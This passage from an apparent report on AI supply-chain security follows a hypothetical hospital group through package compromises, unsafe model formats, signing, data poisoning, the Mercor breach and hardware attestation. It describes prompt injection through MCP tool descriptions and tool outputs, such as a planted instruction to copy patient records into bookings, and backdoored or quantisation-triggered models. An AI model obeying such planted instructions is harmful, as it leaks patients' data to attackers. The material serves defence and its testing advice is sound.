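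A more laborious check is to compare the published package with its public source code. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) treats a mismatch as a warning sign, and LiteLLM used the comparison in March to clear its older versions. The comparison would have caught both March versions, whose malicious code never appeared in the source. It would probably also have caught the October release, since the code came from a different repository, although the malware was compiled, which makes the comparison harder. Few deployers could do this for every package, but the hospital group might manage it for the gateway alone.

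The table shows how each defence would have performed. A deployer can apply the first three without anybody's help.

| Defence | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions and hashes | Works | Works, unless the deployer chose to upgrade that morning |
| Three-day delay | Works | Works |
| Limits on the gateway's connections | Stop theft from the gateway, but not from laptops | The same |
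| Short-lived publishing credentials | Work if builds are also isolated | Fail |
| Isolated builds | Work | Fail |
| Provenance attestation | Works if the project publishes attestations and users require them | Fails, unless it names the source repository and users check the name |

The deployer's defences do better partly because both attacks were conspicuous and short. Pinning and a three-day delay would protect much less against malware that stayed hidden for a month, and the supplier's defences would matter more.

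### Questions for a software supplier

A buyer that has a contract, or is about to sign one, can ask how the supplier builds and releases its software. The two attacks suggest these questions:

- Who can publish a release, and who can switch off the rules that protect releases? No single account should be able to do either alone. LiteLLM's owner account could do the second, which made the first easy.
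- Which credentials can publish a release, where does the supplier keep them, and when do they expire? The answer should cover experimental tools and AI agents that can change code, since the October attacker found the owner's token in one.
- Which outside tools run in the pipeline, and does the supplier pin them by hash? Security scanners count, although engineers may think of them only as protection.
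- When did the supplier last find an exposed credential, and how did it confirm that the old one had stopped working?
- Has the supplier relaxed any release rule in the past year? If so, who approved the change, and is the rule back in force?
- How can a customer confirm that a release came from source code that somebody reviewed?
- How long would it take to withdraw a release from every registry at four in the morning?

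In September LiteLLM could truthfully have given good answers to several of these questions, including the one about pinned tools. The questions about owner accounts and exposed credentials were the most likely to uncover the problem, but only if the person answering knew about the May key. The buyer will learn more from a demonstration than from a written reply. The buyer can pick a recent release and ask the supplier to trace it back to the source code, showing who approved each step. It can also ask to see the record of the last credential the supplier revoked, including the test that proved it no longer worked.

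### Open-source projects without a contract

The maintainers of a free project don't have to answer the hospital group's questions, but much of the evidence is public. An engineer can often find the files that control a project's releases in its repository and check whether the project pins its tools by hash. PyPI advises projects to avoid the GitHub setting `pull_request_target`, which is hard to use securely because outsiders can trigger it. Attestations published with a package show which workflow released it. The engineer can also check how many people maintain the project, how quickly they fix reported flaws, and what they disclosed after past incidents.

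OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, automates part of this work. It scores a public repository from 0 to 10, based on checks such as whether the project pins its dependencies, protects its main code from unreviewed changes and signs its releases. A low score is a good reason to look more closely, but a high score is weaker evidence of security because the tool cannot check how a company stores its tokens. LiteLLM's improvements after March are the kind that raise a project's score, but the fault behind the October attack was in an internal tool that no scan of the gateway's repository would have covered.

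The hospital group can't review every package this way, so it should start with those that handle patient data or access keys, such as the gateway. It could also ask whether it needs the gateway at all. A gateway is most useful to an organisation that uses several models, and the group has one model host, which its software could call directly. The group would have to find another way to log requests and manage keys, but one fewer indirect vendor would have access to patients' notes. LiteLLM benefited from a similar choice in May, when attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package. LiteLLM contacts Mistral's service through ordinary web requests and doesn't use the package, so the malware never ran on its systems.

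If the group keeps the gateway, it may want to become a paying customer. The October attack did not affect the private release for LiteLLM's enterprise customers. LiteLLM has also opened a private registry that gets fixes for the most severe flaws before the public does, because attackers can study a public fix to learn how to exploit the flaw. Users outside the registry get these fixes at the same time as attackers, so they should install them immediately, without the three-day delay.

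Two compromises in seven months are a fair reason to consider another gateway. But any popular gateway holds valuable keys and will attract attackers, and outside specialists have now examined LiteLLM's code more closely than that of many free projects. Trail of Bits, a security company, recently finished a review, and LiteLLM is releasing the fixes over several weeks. Switching would make sense for the hospital group if the new gateway's maintainers could show better control over their owner accounts and credentials. The group would still need the pins, the delay and the firewall with any gateway.

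## Models and agent tools made by others

The hospital group can pin its gateway to a specific version, delay updates and compare each release with the public source code. It has fewer options with its checking model, because nobody can read a model's weights the way they read code. The large model that drafts the notes runs only on the host's machines, so the group can't inspect it. If the assistant is later allowed to take actions, such as booking follow-up appointments, the group will also depend on connectors that other companies wrote.

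### Model files that run code

Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in method of storing objects. A pickle file is a small program. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that Python rebuilds the stored object by following the file's instructions, some of which import a function and call it. That function can run any command on the machine, so a malicious file can steal passwords as soon as somebody loads it, before anyone uses the model.

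Safetensors is a format that Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, released in 2022. It stores only the weights and has no instruction for calling a function. GGUF, a format for running language models efficiently, has no known instruction for this either. But pickle is still common. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues looked at the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45 per cent contained a pickle file, and 21 per cent offered only pickle. Some publishers keep an old pickle copy next to the safetensors one, so a deployer needs to check which file its software loads.

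Safetensors does not protect against backdoors in the weights themselves. Loading a model also requires code that defines its structure, and *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) points out that this code can be malicious too. The code usually comes from a well-known library, but some models need custom code from their own repository, which the Transformers library will run if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. A user who does this to load a safetensors file loses much of the format's protection.

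Some other formats describe the model's structure in text, but loading them can still run an attacker's code. Digregorio and colleagues found six ways to do this in Keras and Skops, two tools that use such formats. In one attack, the text named a Python function for running commands as if it were a layer of the model, and Keras called it. Keras also did not apply its "safe mode" setting to files in its older format, and gave no warning. The developers have fixed all six flaws, though many people still use old versions. Of the 53 practitioners the researchers surveyed, 44 worried about hidden code with safe mode off, but only 8 did with it on.

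### What scanners catch

A scanner searches a file for known signs of malicious code, so it will miss attacks that don't show them. A restricted loader allows only the functions on an approved list. Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners and two restricted loaders on 84 malicious pickle models, some of them artificial, and 252 harmless ones.

| Tool | Type | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
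|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | 40 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | Restricted loader | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader with a list for each library | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 |

PickleBall is the researchers' own tool, and they acknowledge that an attacker might still build an attack from approved functions. The restricted loaders are clearly safer in this test, but they block many harmless models, which tempts people to turn them off. The developers of Flair, a language-processing library, did this so that their models would load.

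Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and displays an overall label. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their attacks several weeks after the flaws became public. Two malicious Skops files received the label "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format. One of the scanners recognised a malicious pickle file when its name ended in `.pkl` but reported "not a pickle" when the name ended in `.json`. A deployer should therefore find out which scanners examined a file before relying on its label.

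### How far flagged models spread

A warning on Hugging Face helps only if developers act on it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, 2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They also looked for software packages from the matching projects, models that others had fine-tuned (trained further) from the flagged ones, and Hugging Face applications that used them.

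| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 | 419 derived models |
| Hugging Face applications | 657 | 1,239 applications |

One of the flagged models classifies the sentiment of text and appears in 449 repositories. Other people have fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which have moved to safetensors. A deployer that picks a derived model should therefore also look up its parent.

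To see how developers load these models, the researchers analysed 1,156 Python files, excluding tests. A program traced each model's name through the code and identified recurring patterns. None of the patterns included a check of the file's hash or origin. The researchers then compared the code with the flaw reported in each model and found 553 places where it would load a flagged model without the relevant safeguard.

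These numbers measure exposure, not actual attacks. A name in a file doesn't prove that the program loads the model, and the most often named model is one that Hugging Face made for testing. Scanners also flag some harmless models. The figure of 553 is probably too high for up-to-date software, because it includes PyTorch code that doesn't explicitly select the restricted loader, which PyTorch has used by default since version 2.6. On the other hand, the search missed private code, where most companies keep their products.

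### What a signature proves

A signature protects against somebody altering a model on its way from the publisher to the deployer. OpenSSF Model Signing is a free tool for this, first released in April 2025, according to OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026). It computes a hash for each file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The deployer checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. If they all match, nobody has changed those files since the publisher signed them, even if an attacker controlled the download site. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends checking after the download and again just before loading, in case somebody has altered the copy on disk.

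The deployer has to decide whose signatures to accept, because an impostor can sign a malicious model with a valid key. A publisher can also sign claims about a model, such as what data it was trained on or how it scored on a test. The signature proves who made the claim, but the claim may still be false.

A signature protects only the files it covers. Publishers often sign the weights but leave out the chat template, the text that software wraps around each request before the model reads it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through such unsigned files. Signing and checking the whole bundle would prevent it. Deployers also have to check the signatures. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. But according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery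 in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), verifying a model when a server downloads it is still a manual step.

A signature on the original model also doesn't cover converted copies. Many people run *quantised* models, whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits so that they fit on a smaller machine. These copies are usually made by someone outside the original publisher. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to rebuild the file exactly from the original. In a small trial with four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings and rebuilt seven of eight files bit for bit, so better records would apparently solve much of the problem. Meanwhile, the hospital group can quantise the signed original itself.

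### Why a matching hash says little about training

Anyone with the same inputs and settings can check a quantisation by repeating it and comparing the results, but training can't be checked this way. Large training runs divide the arithmetic among many chips, and the order of the additions varies from run to run. Because computers round after each step, the order affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. These differences grow over millions of training steps, so two runs on the same data produce different weights and hashes. Even someone who could afford to repeat the training would learn nothing from a mismatch, so hashes can't show whether a publisher trained a model as it claims.

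Cesarano and Monperrus call this the *verifiability* gap. In their example, an attacker takes over a company's training computers and produces a backdoored model, which the company's systems then certify as genuine. Frameworks such as SLSA can't detect this, because the signed record comes from systems the attacker controls.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor either. Suppose the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one note in 100,000. The chance that a test on 1,000 random notes includes it is:

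1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000 ≈ 0.01

That is about 1 per cent, and a single wrong answer would probably look like an ordinary mistake. An attacker can also choose a phrase that no doctor would write and add it to a referral letter when needed.

An attacker can also make the conversion itself the trigger, by preparing a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once it is quantised. Liu and Tsai's rebuilding method wouldn't catch this, because the conversion is done correctly. An internet draft by Sharif, an individual's proposal with no official standing, cites research from 2025 in which quantised models with malicious weights passed standard security checks, with an attack success rate of 88.7 per cent. Deployers should therefore test the exact version they will run.

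Cesarano and Monperrus describe three other gaps. One is in *traceability*, the ability to list everything that went into a model and everything made from it. Developers can merge several models by averaging their weights, and the result may inherit flaws from any of them. On Hugging Face, the record of a model's parents depends on tags in its description. Only 22 per cent of the flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues studied name a parent, though some of the others may not have one.

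*Versioning* means being able to record a set of parts that work together and return to it later. For example, an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves, works properly only with the model it was trained on. If the hospital's engineers updated the checking model but kept an old adapter, no package manager would detect the mismatch.

*Observability* means being able to notice a change in behaviour and find its cause. In the researchers' example, an assistant's answers get worse during two weeks in which the document index, an output filter and the standing instructions all changed. Response times and error rates look normal. Unless the system recorded which version of each part produced each answer, the engineers can only guess at the cause.

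### Hosted models that change without notice

The versioning gap is widest for hosted models, because the host can put a different model behind the same name and the customer has no copy of the old one. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an early study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent in three months. That model is long out of date, but hosts still have the same control. Even a better model can cause trouble if the hospital tuned its instructions and filters to the previous one. A host can also quantise a model or change the software that runs it. Sharif lists replacing a model with a weaker one without notice as a threat, and a host might do this to save on computing costs.

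Many hosts offer a general model name that always points to the latest version, as well as dated names for particular versions. *Version pinning* means using a dated name, so routine upgrades don't surprise the hospital and its engineers have time to test the next version. However, the hospital never receives the weights, so it can't hash them to check that the version hasn't changed and has to trust the host to keep it fixed. Hosts also eventually retire old versions.

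Acceptance tests can catch some of the changes that pinning misses. Suppose the hospital keeps 400 invented consultations with known correct notes, and long experience shows that the assistant leaves out something important in 2 per cent of drafts. A normal test would produce about 8 bad drafts. If the hospital investigates whenever it sees 14 or more, about 3 per cent of normal tests will raise a false alarm. If the error rate doubles to 4 per cent, a single test has about a 73 per cent chance of detecting the change. A weekly test would therefore probably catch it within two weeks, but a much smaller change could go unnoticed for months. The test also covers only the kinds of consultation in the set, so if none involved children, the hospital could miss a change that affected only children's doses.

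### Tools that agents call

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling other programs, known as tools. Many agents connect to their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent. It sends a list of each tool's name, required inputs and plain-language description. The agent's software normally passes this list to the model, which uses it to decide which tools to call. Whoever writes the descriptions can therefore influence what the agent does.

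Suppose the hospital connects its assistant to an outside booking service. A dishonest supplier could add an instruction to the tool's description to copy the patient's full record into the comments box of every booking. If the assistant followed it, the supplier would receive the record in a normal booking request. The firewall would allow the request because bookings need that connection, and the doctor might see only that the appointment had gone through.

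A tool's output is risky for the same reason as the doctored referral letter. The booking service may be honest and still return a comment in which a member of the public has written an instruction to cancel other appointments. Checking the supplier does not protect against text that other people put into its system.

The booking service has no access to patient records, but the agent does, through its database tool. An attacker can use a malicious tool description to reach those records through the agent. When the hospital ranks its suppliers, it should therefore treat each tool supplier as having access to everything the agent can reach, not just what the tool itself can. It also needs to watch for changes to tool descriptions, because the operator of a remote server can rewrite them after the hospital has approved them.

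How often an agent obeys a planted instruction depends on the model, the wording and the rest of the agent's setup, so the hospital needs to test its own. Its engineers can build a harmless server with a forbidden instruction in a tool description and run the agent with invented patients. If the agent ignores the instruction in all 100 trials, it probably obeys that wording less than 3 per cent of the time, since a 3 per cent rate would give 100 clean trials only about 5 per cent of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). But at 1,000 bookings a day, a 3 per cent rate would leak 30 records a day, and a real attacker could try other wordings, so limiting what the agent can do is safer than relying on a good test result.

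### Acceptance checks

Before the hospital group uses a downloaded model, its engineers should:

- Pin the repository to a specific commit, a fixed state of its files, as Hugging Face advises according to Nguyen and colleagues, and record the files' hashes.
- Accept only safetensors or GGUF where possible. If a model comes only as a pickle file, they can use a restricted loader on an isolated machine with no passwords or network connection, and then save the weights as safetensors.
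- Leave `trust_remote_code` off unless somebody has read the code at the pinned commit.
- Check any signature against the expected publisher, and confirm that it covers the templates and settings as well as the weights.
- Test the final version, after tuning and quantisation, on notes with planted errors. An ordinary program that compares each dose with a table of limits should run alongside the model, because a backdoor in the weights can't affect it.

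For a hosted model, they should:

- Use a dated version name and find out when the host will retire that version.
- Run the 400 consultations before launch, before any change of version and every week in between. After an alarm, they should repeat the test before drawing conclusions.
- Record the versions of the model, instructions, filters and document index with every draft, so that they can trace a later fault.

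For an agent tool, they should:

- Read every tool description, save a copy, and block the tool if the description changes until somebody has read the new one.
- Give each tool its own credential with as few rights as possible.
- Stop the agent from opening full patient records during a task that only needs a name and a date.
- Require a person to approve actions that are hard to undo, such as cancelling appointments.
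- Record which calls the agent makes during testing and raise an alert when it makes unusual ones in use, a method that the Coalition for Secure AI calls API profiling.

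## Companies that label, store or process data

An outside booking service can reach patient records only through the hospital's agent. Other suppliers already have patient data, because the hospital group sends them copies or stores the originals with them. An attacker who breaks into one of these companies can reach that data without having to trick a model.

### What data suppliers hold

A labelling firm holds its customers' samples and their instructions on what counts as a good answer. An AI company's instructions can be worth more to a competitor than its samples, because they show what the company is trying to teach its model. The firm may also keep identity documents for the people who do the labelling.

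A *data broker* collects information from many sources and sells it. The buyer's concern is mainly the data it receives. The buyer may not know who first gathered the data, whether the people described in it consented, or whether anyone altered it along the way.

Database vendors may hold complete records. A *vector database* stores the lists of numbers that an embedding model produces from text, so that software can find passages with similar meanings. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that turns these numbers back into words. The system recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages exactly (a token is a word or part of a word), as well as full names from clinical notes. It requires access to the same embedding model, which is often public. A hospital should therefore protect a vector database of clinical notes as carefully as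 the notes themselves.

Analytics and support tools often collect sensitive data by accident. An error-tracking service may receive the full text of a failed request, and a doctor who reports a fault may attach a screenshot with a patient's name on it.

Ordinary business software can also expose an AI supplier's customers. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered the business systems of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, through third-party software. Cathedral said the agents took under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the risk and broke the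 rules of its bug bounty, a scheme for outsiders who report flaws. Cathedral says it followed research standards. Even by Anthropic's account, the intrusion exposed customer details in systems that a review of its models would not have covered. The hospital group should therefore also ask its model host about billing and support software.

### Protections that already exist

Existing security practices are enough for much of this data. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, divides AI data into seven components and matches them with those practices. The right protection depends partly on whether the data is stored, in transit or in use. For stored data, NIST's control SC-28 covers encryption, offline copies and secure storage of the encryption keys. SC-8 covers data in transit. For data in use, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework calls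 for measures such as access limits, monitoring and backups.

The table applies the seven components to the hospital group.

| Component | Hospital example | Existing practices | Left to AI-specific measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Labelled notes | Encryption, access limits, offline copies | Filtering out poisoned examples |
| Testing data | The 400 invented consultations | The same | None named |
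| Model | The checking model | Access limits, checks on the supplier | Tests for backdoors |
| Model architecture | The layout of its layers | The same | Tests for backdoors in the layout |
| Model weights | The numbers it learned | Encryption, two-person approval for access | Tests for backdoors learned from bad data |
| API, through which programs exchange data with a model | The connection to the model host | Access limits, encryption in transit | None named |
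| SDK, a kit of ready-made code for using a service | The host's code in the notes software | Ordinary software checks | None named |

Like checksums, encryption and access limits do nothing about data that an attacker poisoned before anybody collected it.

A component marked "None named" may still be unsafe. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that a comparison with reference data is worthless if an attacker has altered the reference data, so the hospital should keep its 400 consultations away from the suppliers it is testing. Sherman's scheme also suits companies that build models better than those that use them. It has no component for the patient records that the assistant looks up while it works, which are the hospital's most sensitive data.

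### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies and grade their models' answers. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In March 2026 the malware in LiteLLM gave an intruder access to some of Mercor's systems. LiteLLM was therefore an indirect vendor to Meta through Mercor, and Trivy, the scanner the attackers had used to reach LiteLLM, was one step further removed.

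Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, says that the intruder had access between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal data. PyPI blocked the malicious packages on 24 March, but the intrusion continued because stolen credentials work until someone revokes them. A customer whose vendor installed such a package should ask which credentials the vendor has replaced, as well as whether it has removed the package. The letter also calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", which actually describes Trivy.

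The extortion group Lapsus$ said it had Mercor's data, but reports differ on how much it claimed to have. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reported a claim of hundreds of gigabytes. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported a claim of up to four terabytes, including source code and database records. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include workplace messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the claims. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) presents the four terabytes as Mercor's own finding, but neither the letter nor Mercor's public statement of 25 June (Mercor, 2026) gives a volume.

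| Subject | What Mercor confirmed | What others claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Data taken | An intruder downloaded personal data | Up to four terabytes, about three of them interview videos and identity documents |
| People affected | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts; no employees | More than 40,000, according to a lawsuit |
| Customers' information | "Very limited" impact | Customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects, according to unconfirmed reports |
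| Misuse | No evidence of fraud with the experts' data | Lapsus$ put the data up for auction |

The two accounts of the number of people are compatible, since 40,000 is 0.8 per cent of five million, but Mercor has published no total. The accounts of customers' information are harder to reconcile. Mercor says the impact was small because many customers have the experts work on the customers' own platforms. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, and Mercor shared the detailed findings only with each customer.

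Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, and Anthropic had made no public comment on its exposure by early April, according to The Next Web. The worry went beyond personal data, because a company that works for several laboratories may know how each selects its data and judges answers.

Meta has since ended its relationship with Mercor after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's decision unless Mercor no longer counted Meta among those labs. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Some plaintiffs also accuse the company of monitoring contractors and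 using interview recordings to train AI without proper disclosure. Mercor denies the allegations.

Mercor has kept growing since the breach. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports, from a financial document, that its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70 per cent on a year earlier. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that the new valuation is twice that of October 2025. Mercor might have grown faster without the breach, but a buyer can't treat a vendor's commercial success as evidence of good security. About 91 per cent of the first-half revenue came from companies that build large models, so each of them can press Mercor for changes in a way that a hospital group probably couldn't.

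### Poisoned data from a supplier

A data supplier can also do harm through the data it delivers. It may be dishonest, employ someone who is, or pass on material an attacker planted earlier. The amount of bad data an attacker needs therefore matters to a buyer.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on ordinary text with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random words. They tested whether the trained models would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They trained three models for each set-up and varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes, which made 72 models in all.

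One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size tested. The largest model had trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of those tokens. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Buying a bigger dataset therefore protects against poisoning less than one might expect.

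Gibberish is a fairly crude harm that a hospital would notice. The experiment does not show whether 250 documents could teach a large model something subtler, such as overlooking overdoses of one drug, or whether later safety training would remove the backdoor.

Screening by hand is impractical at this scale. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training data contained about 260 million documents. A person reading 10,000 of them at random would have roughly a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. Automatic filters can scan every document and might well catch strings of random words, but a poisoned document can also be fluent and look harmless.

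The hospital's labelled notes are easier to deal with. Suppose the firm returns 5,000 notes and a dishonest labeller has marked overdoses as correct in 50 of them. If doctors recheck 200 notes at random, the chance that they see at least one altered label is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. With only 10 altered labels, it falls to about 33 per cent. Doctors who see an altered label may still take it for an honest mistake, because if honest labellers get 2 per cent of notes wrong, the sample will contain about four errors anyway. The doctors should therefore look for a pattern, such as several errors by one labeller about the same drug.

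The hospital can also send each note to two labellers who don't know each other's answers, and have a doctor settle any disagreement. A single dishonest labeller then couldn't change a label unnoticed, though a dishonest firm still could. Labelling each note twice would cost roughly twice as much, so the hospital might do it only for notes about dangerous drugs.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends holding outside data on an isolated system until it passes automated tests. It also suggests training several models on different parts of the data and comparing them. The hospital could train two checking models on notes from separate groups of labellers, then run both on every draft. If a trigger phrase silenced one model, the other could still flag the overdose. The centre warns that this method is complex and may not suit low-risk systems, but the hospital's checking model is small,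 so it might be able to afford a second.

### Provenance records for data

To divide the notes this way, the hospital needs to know who labelled each one. A useful provenance record lists the note's identifier, a code number for the labeller, the time of labelling, the version of the instructions and any later correction. If the hospital discovers a dishonest labeller, it can remove that person's labels and retrain the model. Without the record, it might have to discard all 5,000.

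When a company buys or downloads a dataset, the organization named on the website may only host the data. Sherman gives the example of a university that offers a public collection of test data. The university may have made the data itself, or it may let outsiders upload whatever they like. A buyer should find out who can add to a collection and who checks the additions.

Tools that track every change to a dataset from its creation are still in development, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. For now, the supplier usually writes the dataset's history, and a dishonest supplier can invent one. The hospital can make this harder by asking for records with each weekly delivery and keeping its own copy, since the supplier would struggle to alter the history later without contradicting those records.

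### Questions for the hospital's labelling firm

The hospital group's inventory still lists the labelling firm's storage provider as unknown. The firm handles only sample notes, so it needs less scrutiny than the database vendor, but the group should identify that provider before it sends the firm another batch.

| Question | A good answer | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| How long do you keep our notes? | 30 days after delivery, including copies in email and support tickets | Ask for the date of the oldest note in storage |
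| Do you train models on them? | No, and neither does the company that runs the labelling website | Read both companies' terms |
| How do you separate customers? | Separate storage and encryption keys for each | Watch a login for another project fail to open the notes |
| What can your contractors see? | Only the notes assigned to them, with no downloads | Log in as a labeller and try |
| Which other companies handle the notes? | A full list, including the storage provider | Compare it with the labelling website's own list of subprocessors |
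| Can you trace each label? | Yes, to a labeller, a time and a version of the instructions | Pick 20 labels and ask for their histories |
| How do you prove deletion? | Deletion logs, and a date when the last backup expires | After that date, have the firm search for an invented note with an unusual name |

The question about separation matters most when competitors share a supplier. Mercor hopes to add Chinese model developers to its customers, who already include their American rivals, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Ownership can create a similar conflict. Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* that OpenAI began phasing out its work with Scale AI, a labelling company, after Scale's deal with Meta. The hospital should ask who owns the labelling firm, and ask again if the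 ownership changes.

Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that an intruder used compromised credentials in October to reach images of Uber drivers' licences held by an AI vendor. The plaintiff had uploaded his licence to verify his identity when he signed up to drive. No court has tested these allegations. But a company that keeps such an image after the identity check is over leaves it exposed to theft, and a driver can't change a licence photograph as easily as a password.

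Proof of deletion is the weakest of the answers. A search for the invented note can show that the firm failed to delete it, but an empty result covers only the places the firm searched. A stronger method is for the hospital to encrypt the notes with a key it controls and destroy the key when the work ends, which makes any remaining encrypted copies unreadable. This doesn't help with unencrypted copies made during the work or with a model that has already learned from the notes. The hospital therefore needs a definite answer about training before it sends anything.

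The hospital can avoid much of the problem by sending less data. Labellers could log in and read the notes on a system that the hospital runs, as Mercor says many of its customers arrange. A break-in at the firm would then expose labellers' passwords, which the hospital could cancel, instead of a store of notes. A labeller could still photograph the screen, so the hospital should also remove names and other identifying details first. It could go further and use invented notes, which contain no patient data, but these may lack the odd mistakes real doctors make, which the checking model has to learn to catch.

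## Chips, servers and firmware

The hospital group can send invented notes to its labelling firm, but its doctors need real ones, which a computer has to decrypt before it can process them. Anyone who controls that computer's chips or firmware may be able to read or change the decrypted notes. *Firmware* is software built into equipment. It starts before the operating system, and ordinary security programs rarely examine it. The group rents accelerators from its cloud company but owns the servers that run the gateway, so it faces these risks as both a tenant and an owner.

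### From design to disposal

The table shows who could tamper with a server at each stage of its life. "Demonstrated" means researchers have carried out the attack.

| Stage | Who could tamper | What they would gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | An engineer at the chip maker or at a firm that licenses circuits to it | A hidden way past later protections, in every chip of that design | Feared |
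| Manufacture | A worker or intruder at the chip factory | The same, perhaps only in selected chips | Feared |
| Assembly | A maker of boards or servers | An extra part, or altered firmware | Alleged, never confirmed |
| Shipping and resale | A spy agency or a dishonest reseller | Remote access, or profit from fakes | Documented |
| Installation | A technician or data centre employee | Direct access to memory and ports | Demonstrated |
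| Updates | Anyone with an administrator's password or a way round the login | Control that survives a reinstalled operating system | Documented |
| Disposal | A scrap dealer, or whoever buys from one | Data and passwords left on the machine | Documented |

Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign targets, installed backdoors in them and sent them on. Others tamper with equipment only for money. In 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco network equipment, much of it old devices altered to look new. Some of it ended up in hospitals, and even a counterfeit with no hidden code can fail without warning.

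The evidence for the best-known story of tampering during assembly is much weaker. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server boards made for Supermicro, an American company. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added to a chip during manufacture could bypass every other protection. A government might pay for such a backdoor to steal a leading AI model, but an attacker who wanted a hospital's records would probably look for an unpatched server first.

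### How a chip proves what it is running

NVIDIA's accelerators, known as GPUs, show how the main protections build on one another. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes these protections for two generations of chip, Hopper and the newer Blackwell.

1. The maker burns a secret key into each chip. The key and the circuits that use it form the *root of trust*, the part that every later check relies on and that software can't change. The buyer has to trust the maker to have built the chip honestly and kept its secrets.
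2. When the GPU starts, it checks that NVIDIA has signed its firmware, and it refuses to run anything else. The hardware then blocks changes until the next reset. But a signature doesn't show that firmware is free of flaws, and an old version with a known flaw may still have a valid one.
3. In *hardware attestation*, the chip reports which firmware it has loaded and signs the report. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the report with a list of approved versions. The report describes the machine when the chip made it, so it can miss an attack an hour later.
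4. *Memory isolation* keeps the machine's owner away from the customer's work. The server's main processor, or CPU, runs that work in a *confidential virtual machine*, a software computer whose memory it encrypts with a key that the owner's software never holds. This does not protect the customer from its own programs. A malicious LiteLLM release inside the virtual machine could still read everything there.
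5. The CPU and GPU agree on a temporary key and encrypt whatever passes between them. The customer releases its data only after the attestation succeeds. The owner still can't read the data, but can switch the machine off.

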